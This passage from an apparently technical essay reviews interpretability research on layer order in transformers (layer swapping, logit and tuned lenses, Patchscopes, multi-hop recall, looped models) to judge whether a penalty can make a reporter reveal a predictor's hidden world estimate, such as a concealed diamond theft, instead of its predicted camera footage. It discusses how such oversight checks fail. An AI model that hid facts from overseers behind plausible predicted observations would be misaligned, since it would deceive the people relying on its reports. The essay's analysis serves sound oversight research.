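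Experiments on newer models have found similar regions. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared swapping two layers with overwriting one with a copy of the other. Garcia measured the change in output by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping changed the output less than overwriting for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, and swapping layers 25 and 26 gave a divergence of only 0.001. Garcia concludes that when a swap makes little difference, each layer's contribution is nearly independent of the other's. That doesn't follow, because swapping two identical layers changes nothing even if the second depends on the first's output. The parallel experiments are therefore better evidence of independence.

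Two groups found an important boundary at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Garcia reports that removing layer 6 raised perplexity by 74%, while removing layer 17 raised it by 2.5%. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped or repeated every possible block of consecutive layers while the model answered exam questions. Accuracy collapsed when a block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers beyond layer 25 did little harm, and running layers 18 to 22 twice slightly improved the score.

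In six models, Westerhoff and colleagues also searched for a separate arrangement of skipped and repeated layers for each question. For most questions, they found an arrangement that was shorter than the normal pass and still gave the right answer. Because the search checked each attempt against the correct answer, some of these successes may be luck. A network trained to choose an arrangement in advance learned to favour the normal pass in every model.

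Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured dependence between layers more directly. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed, relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added. Layers in the second half had much less effect on one another, although each mattered about as much for the final prediction, which suggests that they make largely separate adjustments to it. The measurements came from ten maths problems, but each was the largest change at any position in any problem, so an occasional strong dependence in that sample would have shown up.

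This makes the ancestor count a poor guide to the order in which a model's computations must run. At position 100, reading layer 25 instead of layer 15 adds 1,000 steps to the penalty. In Llama 2 7B, those layers can run in random order and the model is still usable, though worse. If the world estimate appeared at layer 15 and the predicted observation at layer 25, much of the difference in penalty could reflect where training happened to put each computation. The count would be a better guide if the two were on opposite sides of a boundary like the one at layer 6 in Qwen3-8B.

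An average over ordinary text can hide a chain of steps that matters only occasionally. Sun and colleagues found that changing the order of layers hurt performance most on mathematical and reasoning tasks. In one example, Llama 2 7B with some layers run in parallel set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 3 × $16.50 as $50.50. A perfectly concealed theft might depend on a similarly fragile chain. Since such thefts are rare, breaking that chain would barely change the model's perplexity.

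Csordás and colleagues looked for longer chains in harder problems and didn't find them. Neither harder maths questions nor questions with more reasoning steps shifted the important computation to later layers. Small models they trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps, so the result may depend on how a model learned the task.

Tolerance for reordering also varies with the kind of transformer. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tested models that make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, average accuracy was 80.6% with the layers in their trained order, 65.0% after shuffling and 68.2% with the order reversed. Reversal also moves the first and last layers, which harms language models too, so these figures aren't directly comparable with results from reordering only the middle layers. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) examined looped language models, which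 run the same block of layers several times. Swapping pairs of layers harmed a fully looped model more than an ordinary one.

Some designs have no fixed layer order. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that chooses the order of its layers while it runs. On sudoku and maze problems, it used different orders for different solution strategies, and on text the order varied with the language and script. The same layer could be early for one input and late for another, so its label doesn't show how much computation came before it. The penalty would have to count the steps the model ran.

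## Order as the first layer from which a quantity can be read

Another way to define "early" is to ask where someone looking at the activations can first find a quantity. Choose a method M for reading activations and a standard for counting a reading as successful. Let r(A) be the first layer from which M reads quantity A to that standard. Then A comes before B in readability order if

r(A) < r(B)

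For example, a probe might first detect at layer 12 that the diamond is gone, and at layer 20 what the footage will show. By that method, the world estimate comes before the predicted observation. Unlike dependence order, readability order depends on what the activations represent. It also depends on the method, the token position and the standard of success.

### Drafts of the output

The logit lens, which applies the model's output head to the stream h after some layer, dates from 2020:

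LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) × W

Here LayerNorm rescales the vector and W is the head's output matrix. In GPT-2, the intermediate predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one, and often came close to it long before the last layer. This fits poorly with the idea that a model works out the state of the world first and the output last, since some version of the output is already present halfway through the layers.

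The logit lens works only if a middle layer represents tokens in roughly the way the output matrix expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes several models where this fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 in a sample text. The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer l:

TunedLens(h, l) = LogitLens(A(l) × h + b(l))

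Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct next token, learning facts that the model lacks would not improve the lens's fit. On the same GPT-Neo text, this lens gave sensible predictions well before layer 21, so the first readable layer changed with the lens even though the model stayed the same.

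An early prediction may also be little more than a guess. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four language models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Across the four models, later layers replaced about 60–80% of the early top predictions.

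These guesses can distort readability order. When Pythia-6.9B labelled the sentiment of texts, its top label was, on average, "positive" until the last layer. A lens would therefore seem to find the right answer very early for positive texts and very late for negative ones, even if the model did the same work for both. If the diamond almost always stays on its pedestal, a lens might likewise find "diamond on its pedestal" in the first layer of the vault's predictor, before the predictor has computed anything about this particular robber.

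The Jacobian lens, a newer method introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), gives a different impression of the middle layers. It replaces all the layers above l with one matrix, J(l), which measures how a small change to the stream at layer l changes the final stream at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. The output matrix then turns J(l) × h into a list of words that the activation h makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

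When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the Jacobian lens found "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. In the last few layers it found the next token. This is closer to the order that the downstream-variable penalty assumes, with an assessment of the situation in the middle and the coming output at the end. The result doesn't rule out an early draft of the output, because the Jacobian lens tests for anything the model might say later and the tuned lens tests only for the next token. The Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, so it can't show what the model computes there.

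### Questions with a missing step

Researchers can test for an order more directly with prompts that have an unstated intermediate answer. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify the performer, John Lennon (the bridge entity), and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. If the model takes these steps in order, the bridge entity should become readable at an earlier layer than the answer.

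Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for bridge entities with Patchscopes, a method that uses a language model to put an activation into words. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and copy the activation at one site.
2. Run the model on another prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with the letter x.
3. Replace the activation at x, in some layer, with the copied one.
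4. Let the model continue the text. If it describes John Lennon, count the original site as encoding him.

Biran and colleagues tried every layer as the source of the activation and every layer as its destination, and generated three continuations for each pair. They counted a source layer if any of its continuations mentioned the entity.

They tested six models with between 32 and 80 layers, after removing questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing. In all six, for questions the models answered correctly, the bridge became readable at the last token of "Imagine" at an earlier layer, on average, than the answer did at the last token of the question. The mean layers in Llama 3 8B were 8.9 for the bridge and 13.5 for the answer. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B they were 27.1 and 30.7.

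Information has to pass from the first position to the second for this to be one chain of reasoning. Biran and colleagues looked for signs of this transfer by blocking attention between the two positions and by searching for the bridge at the last token. They detected it in 78% of the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The first layer at which they detected it was 10.2 on average, which is between the two hops.

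The order is less clear when both readings come from the same position. At the last token of the question, the answer became readable before the bridge in three of the six models, including Llama 3 8B, where the mean layer was 13.5 for the answer and 14.3 for the bridge. The hop-by-hop account can still be correct, since the bridge could contribute to the answer from the earlier position without ever being readable at the later one. But researchers can get opposite orders from the same questions by choosing different positions.

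Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked for each fact separately. They suspected that the model sometimes resolved the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the second fact. They tested this by back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and reruns the model from there. Back-patching produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

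Back-patching is good evidence that more processing could have corrected the model's answers to many of these questions. It is weaker evidence about order, because a question counted as corrected if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some of the successes were probably luck. The copied activation might also help the model recall the answer directly, without improving the second hop.

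A small model gives cleaner evidence for hop-by-hop computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts that linked entities at random. With the logit lens, they could read the bridge entity by layer 5, at the position of the first relation. The answer became more probable after that layer, at the position of the second relation. They then replaced the layer-5 activation with one from a different fact that shared the same bridge entity. Late in training, the model still usually gave the right answer after this swap but failed more often when the replacement was random noise, so it was using the bridge entity to reach the answer.

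The same model almost always failed when the second fact had appeared in training only by itself, never as the second step of a question. Zhang and colleagues found that for single facts, the lower layers produced the answer and the upper layers only passed it to the output. The upper layers therefore never learned to look up those facts. This supports Biran and colleagues' explanation of why a second hop can come too late.

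*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes from several such studies that different layers handle different steps. But a transformer trained on random links has to follow them, because nothing in the question makes one answer more likely than another. By contrast, someone who hears a real question such as "On which continent was the author of..." can guess the answer fairly well without knowing who the author is.

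### Answers that appear before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on real questions with up to four hops and found that the order often reverses. The questions came from MQuAKE, a dataset that lists the intermediate facts behind each question and gives several wordings. For each model, they kept the questions for which it answered both the whole question and every single-hop question correctly, which left 408 for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3.

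They read the activations with Patchscopes, using the same prompt and settings as Biran and colleagues. The table gives the average first layer from which they could read the first bridge entity (at the last token of the question's subject) and the final answer (at the last token of the question).

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
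| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

The answer becomes readable first only in Llama 3's four-hop averages, not in GPT-J's, and neither model's averages show an inversion at two hops. The inversion looks stronger when only the last token is read. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable there at layer 4.24 on average, the third bridge entity at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43, which is the reverse of the order in which a person would find them.

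Individual questions vary a lot around these averages. Liu and colleagues also compared the two layers question by question for Llama 3, wherever they could read both the first bridge entity and the answer.

| Hops | Questions compared | Answer strictly first | Answer first or in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

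So the answer came first for many two-hop questions, although it did not come first on average. The four-hop figure (95% confidence interval 61.0% to 77.4%) covers fewer than half of the 275 questions that Llama 3 answered correctly. For the others, Patchscopes missed the bridge, the answer or both.

Some of these readings are probably accidental. Patchscopes tends to produce random text when the activation comes from a shallow layer, and random text often mentions well-known countries and cities. In a 32-layer model, trying every destination layer three times produces 96 continuations for each source layer. If each continuation independently had a 1% chance of mentioning France by accident, the chance of at least one mention would be 62%. A single accident can make an entity seem to appear too early, and readings from later layers can't correct that.

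Liu and colleagues checked for accidental readings by discarding the 90% of continuations least similar to the question. For Llama 3's four-hop questions, this raised the average layer for the answer at the last token from 4.24 to 5.76, compared with 5.93 for the bridge. The answer still came before the bridge, but by less than a fifth of a layer. When they applied the filter to each question separately, the gap was about 0.8 of a layer. The answer also seemed to be readable at the subject token from layer 4.64, but the first filter raised that to 10.26, so accidental readings can have a large effect.

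Accidents alone don't easily explain the four-hop result, though. If they made the bridge and the answer appear too early equally often, they would push the share of inversions towards one half, not 70%. They would have to make the answer appear too early more often than the bridge, which could happen if four-hop questions more often ended in a country or another common name.

Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many related facts at once, including the likely answer, and that attention in deeper layers selects from them. On this account, the hop-by-hop route is often the most likely one, but the model can also recall an answer directly from the wording of the question. Since they examined only questions that the models answered correctly, their count includes correct early guesses but excludes wrong ones, so some of what look like early conclusions could be guesses.

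To test whether the early readings mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, doing this in shallow layers near the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than doing it at the subject. In Llama 3, the effect near the end was much weaker than at the subject. This is odd because Llama 3 is the model whose four-hop averages put the answer first. Its early answers may be easy to read but not very important to its prediction.

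These experiments make it hard to claim that language models generally compute intermediate facts before answers. Biran and colleagues' two-hop averages are still valid, but they don't safely generalize to longer questions or to every individual question. Both models Liu and colleagues tested are fairly small and old, and larger models may behave differently.

A bridge entity is only an analogue of a world estimate. The correct answer depends on it, as the footage depends on where the diamond is, but it is a single name, while a world estimate could consist of many quantities at many positions. The result is still a reason to worry about the penalty, because a predictor could often guess the footage without knowing what happened to the diamond.

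### A reader that does the computing

Even a perfectly reliable reading doesn't show that the model has computed the quantity at that layer. For example, both small networks from the discussion of dependence order have the world estimate w = x₁ AND x₂ and the predicted observation o = w XOR x₃, but network A computes w first and network B computes o first.

Suppose the residual stream keeps each input and each result as a separate number. Then even a very weak reader, which can only test whether one of these numbers is above a threshold, can detect w and o exactly where the networks write them.

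A linear probe can read w from the inputs, before either network has computed anything, because x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. It can't read o from them. A linear score for o would have to be positive for (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and negative for (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). But each pair of inputs adds up to (1, 1, 1), so the two pairs' scores must have equal totals, which is impossible if one total is positive and the other negative.

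A probe with one hidden layer can read both from the inputs, using the same three-neuron formula that network B uses to compute o.

| Reader | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| One number and a threshold | w at layer 1, o at layer 2 | o at layer 1, w at layer 2 |
| Linear probe | w at layer 0, o at layer 2 | w at layer 0, o at layer 1 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | Both at layer 0 | Both at layer 0 |

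Here layer 0 means the inputs. In network B, the weak reader can read o from an earlier layer than w, the linear probe can read w from an earlier layer than o, and the strongest probe first reads both from the same layer. The linear probe's order is the opposite of the order in which network B computes the two quantities.

Patchscopes is a far stronger reader than any of these, because an activation inserted near the bottom of a 32-layer model passes through nearly the whole model again. If the activation at layer 4 encodes the question but not the answer, the layers above the insertion point might compute the answer, and Patchscopes would then indicate that it was present at layer 4. Biran and colleagues count it as an advantage that Patchscopes can read the bridge from early layers where the logit lens doesn't rank it among the top tokens. The bridge may be there in a form the logit lens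 can't read, but the model may also have finished computing it after the insertion.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether methods of this kind need the activations. They asked about facts such as a country's currency, and compared Patchscopes with giving the reading model only the original text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the model being read and the reading model, Patchscopes scored 0.38 on average and the text alone scored 0.64. A separate model could partly reconstruct the text from a single activation, and answering from that reconstruction did about as well as Patchscopes on three of the six sets of questions.

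Li and colleagues also tested readers that had knowledge the original model lacked. These readers often answered from their own knowledge. This problem doesn't arise in the multi-hop experiments, where the reader is a copy of the original model, but a copy can still compute something earlier than the original would. Li and colleagues' results don't establish that this happened in the multi-hop experiments, which used different questions and a different way of choosing activations.

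A weaker reader reduces this risk but misses more. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes could read the bridge at the subject in only 46% of the questions that the model answered correctly. The model may have answered the rest without the bridge, or the method may have failed to read it. A linear probe would likewise miss a theft that the predictor represents nonlinearly.

A world estimate and a predicted observation are also hard to compare because researchers usually find them by different methods. They can look for the predicted observation with a lens, which needs no labels because the model outputs that observation. Finding the world estimate usually requires a probe trained on examples that people have labeled, and people can't label the cases that matter most. If one method is stronger, the two quantities may first become readable at different layers only because the methods differ. Using the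 same kind of probe for both would be fairer, though it wouldn't make the two quantities equally easy to compute from the inputs. To learn whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to edit the activations, as they have done with models trained on board games.

### When the code changes between layers

A network may also represent a quantity at every layer but encode it differently in different layers. Suppose layers 1 to 21 represent a missing diamond by a positive value along some direction, and later layers represent it by a negative value. Probes trained separately for each layer would detect the missing diamond at every layer. A probe that applied the later layers' encoding to every layer would give the opposite of the correct answer before layer 22, and someone relying on it might conclude that the information first appeared at layer 22.

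Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues reported a reversal of roughly this kind in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026). They used Greek, in which a verb can come before or after its subject without changing the meaning, because word endings show who did what to whom. They gave 128 sentences to Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek-English model, and summarised each layer's activations by their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. A linear probe then used these four numbers to distinguish the usual word order from the verb-first order.

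Probes trained on one layer between about 5 and 19 generally worked on the others in that range. Around layer 22, most of the probe's coefficients changed sign, so values that had indicated verb-first order now indicated the usual order. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 and tested on early ones had an AUROC below 0.5, so it tended to rank the sentences the wrong way round.

That probe gave nearly every sentence the same label. It labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as having the usual order, but it did the same for 98.0% of the sentences that really had the usual order, so the 99.3% doesn't show a reversal. Its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. The AUROC is better evidence for a change of code because it doesn't depend on where the probe puts the boundary between the two labels.

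The evidence is quite indirect. Four summary statistics discard most of the information in the activations, so the reversal might not correspond to any single direction in the residual stream. Probes also performed close to chance in the final layers, so their coefficients there may mean little. Two related models showed the same broad pattern, but Zacharopoulos and colleagues didn't edit any activations to test whether the models use this information.

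Evidence is stronger for a gradual change of code across layers. The tuned lens needs a separate correction for each layer, and a correction learned at one layer works well on nearby layers but worse on distant ones. A reporter with a separately trained head at every layer could adapt to such changes, but it would have to learn a new rule for each layer. A reporter with one shared head might be most accurate at the layers whose code it can read, even if the predictor computed the fact much earlier.

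## Order when estimates are refined at every layer

The first readable layer marks order well if a quantity is absent below that layer and present above it. But a network may instead start with a rough estimate and improve it at every layer, which is called iterative refinement. For example, the vault's predictor might put the chance that the diamond is gone at 30% after one layer, 60% after five and 95% after twenty. No single layer computes whether the diamond was stolen, though one can still ask at which layer the estimate stops changing.

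### Refinement in image networks

The idea comes from research on image classifiers with skip connections. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that groups of consecutive blocks estimate the same features. The first block in a group makes a rough estimate, and the others improve it without changing what each feature stands for. They wanted to explain why removing or shuffling layers harmed these networks so little. If every layer built a new representation out of the previous one, removing a layer would leave the next one with input it couldn't use.

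Write a(k) for the value of a feature after block k, and A for the value it is approaching. Their condition for refinement is that the error averages zero over all images:

E[a(k) − A] = 0

They tested this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network with four groups of blocks. The average error stayed close to zero in the first three groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last group, the estimates were too low.

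This is a fairly weak test. The condition implies only that each block's addition averages zero, and a block that wrote something entirely new could also satisfy that. The shrinking spread adds little evidence, because fewer additions remain as a feature gets closer to the end of its group.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a more specific account. If a block adds a small vector F to the representation h, then

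loss(h + F) ≈ loss(h) + F · (gradient of the loss at h)

Training lowers the loss, so it encourages each block to add a vector that points against the loss gradient. In four image classifiers, the additions pointed that way on average at every block, most clearly at the higher ones. In two of the networks, the first few blocks also changed the representation drastically, and removing them ruined the predictions. Higher blocks made small changes, and many of the images they corrected were borderline cases, where a probability shift of less than 10% was enough to change the answer. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that lower blocks mostly build a representation and higher blocks mostly refine it.

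The loss in this argument measures errors in the network's output, which for the vault's predictor is the footage. The argument is therefore a reason to expect successive layers to improve the predicted footage, but to improve the estimate of the world only where that helps the prediction.

### Two estimates that improve together

Let w(l) be the world estimate after layer l, o(l) the predicted observation, and x whatever else the residual stream contains. If each layer can use both estimates to improve both, then

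w(l+1) = w(l) + F(w(l), o(l), x)

o(l+1) = o(l) + G(w(l), o(l), x)

where F and G may differ from layer to layer. Here o(5) depends on w(4), which depends on o(3). Dependence order can rank these versions, but it can't put one estimate as a whole before the other. If w(4) and o(4) are at the same site, a penalty on upstream computation also charges the same for both.

Settling order compares when the two estimates stop changing. For a quantity A and a tolerance ε, define the settling layer as

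s(A, ε) = the first layer l such that |A(k) − A(final)| ≤ ε for every layer k from l to the last

The world estimate settles before the predicted observation if s(w, ε) < s(o, ε). An estimate counts as settled only if it stays close to its final value in every later layer, because it can pass close to that value, move away and come back.

Suppose the world estimate starts at a distance of 1 from its final value and this error halves at every layer, so it is 0.5^l after l layers. The predicted observation starts closer to its final value, perhaps because the camera nearly always shows the same room, but improves more slowly, with an error of 0.4 × 0.8^l.

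| Layer | World error | Observation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.164 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.131 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.105 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.084 |

At a tolerance of 0.4, the observation settles at layer 0 and the world estimate at layer 2. At 0.3, both settle at layer 2. At 0.1, the world estimate settles at layer 4 and the observation at layer 7. The network is the same in all three cases, and nothing in it determines which tolerance is right.

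In this table, neither error affects the other. Suppose instead that each layer also adds a tenth of each estimate's old error to the other's new error. The observation's error then rises to 0.42 at layer 1 before it falls, so at a tolerance of 0.4 both estimates settle at layer 2. At a tolerance of 0.1, the world estimate settles at layer 5 and the observation at layer 11.

The layer at which an estimate settles also depends on its units. If a change of units divided the observation's error by ten, the observation would settle at layer 0 even at a tolerance of 0.1. Developers could reduce this problem by expressing both estimates as probabilities, such as the probability that the diamond is gone and the probability that the footage will show an empty pedestal, but they would still have to choose a tolerance.

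An estimate can also settle on the wrong value, because the definition compares it with the model's own final estimate, not with the truth. Under this definition, every estimate settles by the last layer, even if it was still changing quickly in the final layers.

### The two halves of a language model

The layer-skipping experiments by Csordás and colleagues are good evidence of refinement in large language models. They found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B have little effect on one another. They also skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed what the model computed at those later positions, while skipping one in the second half made almost no difference, except for a few layers near the top. So the second half works mostly on predicting the next token.

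Other measurements also change near the middle. The layers' contributions, relative to the size of the residual stream, drop sharply there and grow again only in the last few layers. Through much of the first half, a layer's contribution tends to point against the existing stream, which suggests that the layer is erasing something. In the second half, it tends to point the same way, which suggests that the layer is strengthening what is already there. The logit lens's predictions also start to approach the final prediction around the middle, in both their probabilities and their top five tokens.

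This is the best support so far for a rough version of the order that the penalty assumes. If the first half gathers information and the second half turns it into a prediction, a reporter that reads near the middle should find most of what the model has computed. But the experiments separate information that later positions use from adjustments to the current prediction, and the information that later positions use could include drafts of the output as well as facts about the world. The logit lens also reads early layers poorly, so part of the change it shows may only reflect where the lens starts to work, though the skipping experiments don't have this problem.

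The evidence for finer divisions is much weaker. If a model solved a problem one step at a time, longer problems should need later layers, but Csordás and colleagues found no such shift. They looked for one with a depth score

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the average effect that skipping layer l has on later layers at future positions. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. They used 20 problems from each difficulty level of MATH, a set of hard maths problems, and 20 MQuAKE questions for each number of hops.

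Another experiment replaced the residual stream at one token with an average taken from other problems, at each layer in turn, to see how far into the model that token still mattered. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model did later steps in later layers, one would expect the numbers for those steps to matter deeper into the model, but they didn't. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

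These results don't rule out short chains of reasoning. A depth score averages over everything a layer does, so it could easily miss a delay of a few layers in one step. Biran and colleagues found an average gap of only 3.6 layers between the bridge entity and the answer in Llama 3 70B. Still, a conclusion that takes more steps to reach won't necessarily appear at a much later layer.

To study what deeper models do with their extra layers, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's activations. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer halfway up the small model matched one roughly halfway up the large model. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers, in smaller steps. If so, "layer 20" means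 little without the total number of layers. However, the experiment covered only one pair of models, and a map can predict most of an activation while missing a small but important new computation.

The boundary's location also varies between models. In Qwen 3 32B, early layers seemed to make very little use of one another's results from earlier positions. The model began to combine information across positions around layer 40, and a single layer moved most of that information.

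### Guesses that change until the last layers

Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that later layers replace most early guesses of common words, a pattern they call "guess-then-refine". When the first-layer prediction in Pythia-6.9B was a rarer word, later layers almost always replaced it.

The lens might have favoured common words, because its training gives them more weight. Gupta and colleagues therefore retrained it with the weight of the token "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent prediction in early layers, so the lens's training probably doesn't explain the result.

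They also measured when the eventual prediction first became the top prediction. The averages for Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, vary widely:

| What the model predicts | Approximate layer |
|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "the" | 5 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | 20 |
| A fact that is one token long | 15 |
| First token of a three-token fact | 27 |
| Second token of that fact | 20 |
| Third token of that fact | 12 |

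These figures mark first appearances, so they describe readability order. But Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer after which the prediction stayed within a given rank through the final layer. That measure is very close to settling order, with the rank as the tolerance, and it gave a similar pattern.

No single layer separates finished predictions from unfinished ones. At layer 15, Pythia may have settled on "the" in one sentence and be far from settling on a name in another. Some of this difference is due to luck, since an early guess of "the" is often correct and so counts as an early answer. The figures for facts come only from correct answers, where the first token of a longer answer needed more layers than a one-token answer. That difference disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact.

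When an answer counts as settled depends on the tolerance. For example, in Pythia-6.9B, the four options of MMLU exam questions (A, B, C and D) usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the model, but the one ranked first kept changing after that. The answer therefore settles by about the middle if it only has to be in the top four, but may settle only near the end if it has to be the top prediction.

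Gupta and colleagues checked this division with an intervention that doesn't use the lens. While a model was answering an MMLU question, they replaced its activation at one layer with the activation from the same layer in a run that judged the sentiment of a text. The model still gave one of the answer letters when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The set of possible answers was therefore in place by some middle layer.

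In three of the four models, the lens predicted that layer well. It failed in Llama 3 8B, partly because it kept ranking "neutral" highly, which wasn't one of the permitted sentiment labels. An answer can therefore seem to settle late because of the list of words researchers compare it with.

These measurements all track output tokens. They show that a predicted observation can settle at almost any layer, but not whether a world estimate settles before it. Researchers would have to follow both estimates through the same runs, with comparable tolerances, to find out.

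### Layers that run in a loop

Some transformers are designed for refinement, and run the same layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a language model called Huginn that has only eight layers. Two layers turn the input into a representation e, a core of four layers runs in a loop, and two more layers produce the prediction. If R is the core and s(i) is the state after i iterations, then

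s(i) = R(e, s(i − 1))

The initial state s(0) is random noise. After 32 iterations, the model has run 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Layer 70 in this count is the fourth layer of the core on its 17th run. It uses the same weights as on the first run, so its number reflects only how many iterations have taken place.

The extra iterations improve the answers. When the model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it solved none with one iteration and about 35–42% with 32, depending on how strictly Geiping and colleagues marked the answers. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text, the model came close to its best score with only about eight iterations.

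Geiping and colleagues also let the model stop early, treating its output as settled once the KL divergence between predictions from two successive iterations fell below 0.0005. The number of iterations varied with the subject, and questions about moral scenarios took about 3.5 more on average than questions about high school mathematics. Stopping early lowered the model's score on a test of conversation only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

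An estimate can change little from one layer to the next and still be far from its final value. In the worked example, the observation's error falls by only 0.08 between layers 0 and 1. Under a rule that counts an estimate as settled once the change is below 0.1, the observation would settle at layer 1, when its error is still 0.32. The world estimate would settle at layer 4 under the same rule. So at a tolerance of 0.1, the observation settles before the world estimate when measured by the latest change, but after it when measured by distance from the final value.

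Iteration counts are also hard to compare between tokens. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state instead of noise, the model needed one or two fewer iterations. If one token stops after 8 iterations and a later token runs for 20, the later token's last 12 iterations all attend to the state that the first token reached at iteration 8. Dependence order is still well defined, but working it out requires a record of the run.

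A looped model might also never settle. Geiping and colleagues found tokens whose states orbited or kept drifting in one direction. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that this was rare. On GSM8K questions, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed state, or 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used to show orbits. These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by inspecting examples.

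Blayney and colleagues compared Huginn with three other looped models. In three of the four, each layer in the loop approached a fixed state of its own. The residual stream still changed from one layer to the next, but after enough iterations it repeated the same cycle. The exception was Ouro, which runs 24 layers four times and kept drifting with more iterations.

The design of the loop affects whether it settles. In small models based on the Parcae design, Blayney and colleagues controlled how much of the state carried over from one iteration to the next. With a factor of 0.25, predictions stayed equally good well beyond the 16 iterations used in training. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

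In such a cycle, order depends partly on where one starts counting. Suppose the world estimate is clearest in the second layer of a loop and the predicted observation in the fourth. Each world estimate then comes before the predicted observation in the same iteration and after the one in the previous iteration.

Ouro shows something like this alternation. The logit lens decoded the model's answers fairly accurately by the end of each loop, but its accuracy fell in the early layers of the next loop before recovering. Attention patterns also repeated in every loop, and one loop of Ouro resembled the whole depth of an ordinary Llama model. Any division between gathering information and refining a prediction may therefore occur several times in one run.

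In a looped transformer, "early" could mean early within a loop or in an early loop. A penalty on total computation favours early loops. In Ouro, a draft of the prediction at the end of the first loop takes 24 layers at each position, while a better world estimate in the middle of the third loop would require 60. The penalty would therefore favour the draft, even if the world estimate came before the prediction within every loop.

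A designer can give the iteration number more meaning by making it part of the input. The model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) adds a vector for the current step each time its shared core runs, so the same weights can do different work at different steps. Geiping and colleagues tried a similar change but found that their model could no longer make use of more iterations than it had run in training. Even with step numbers, the design does not reserve the early steps for the world and the late ones for the observation.

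## Whether the world estimate and the predicted observation are separate variables

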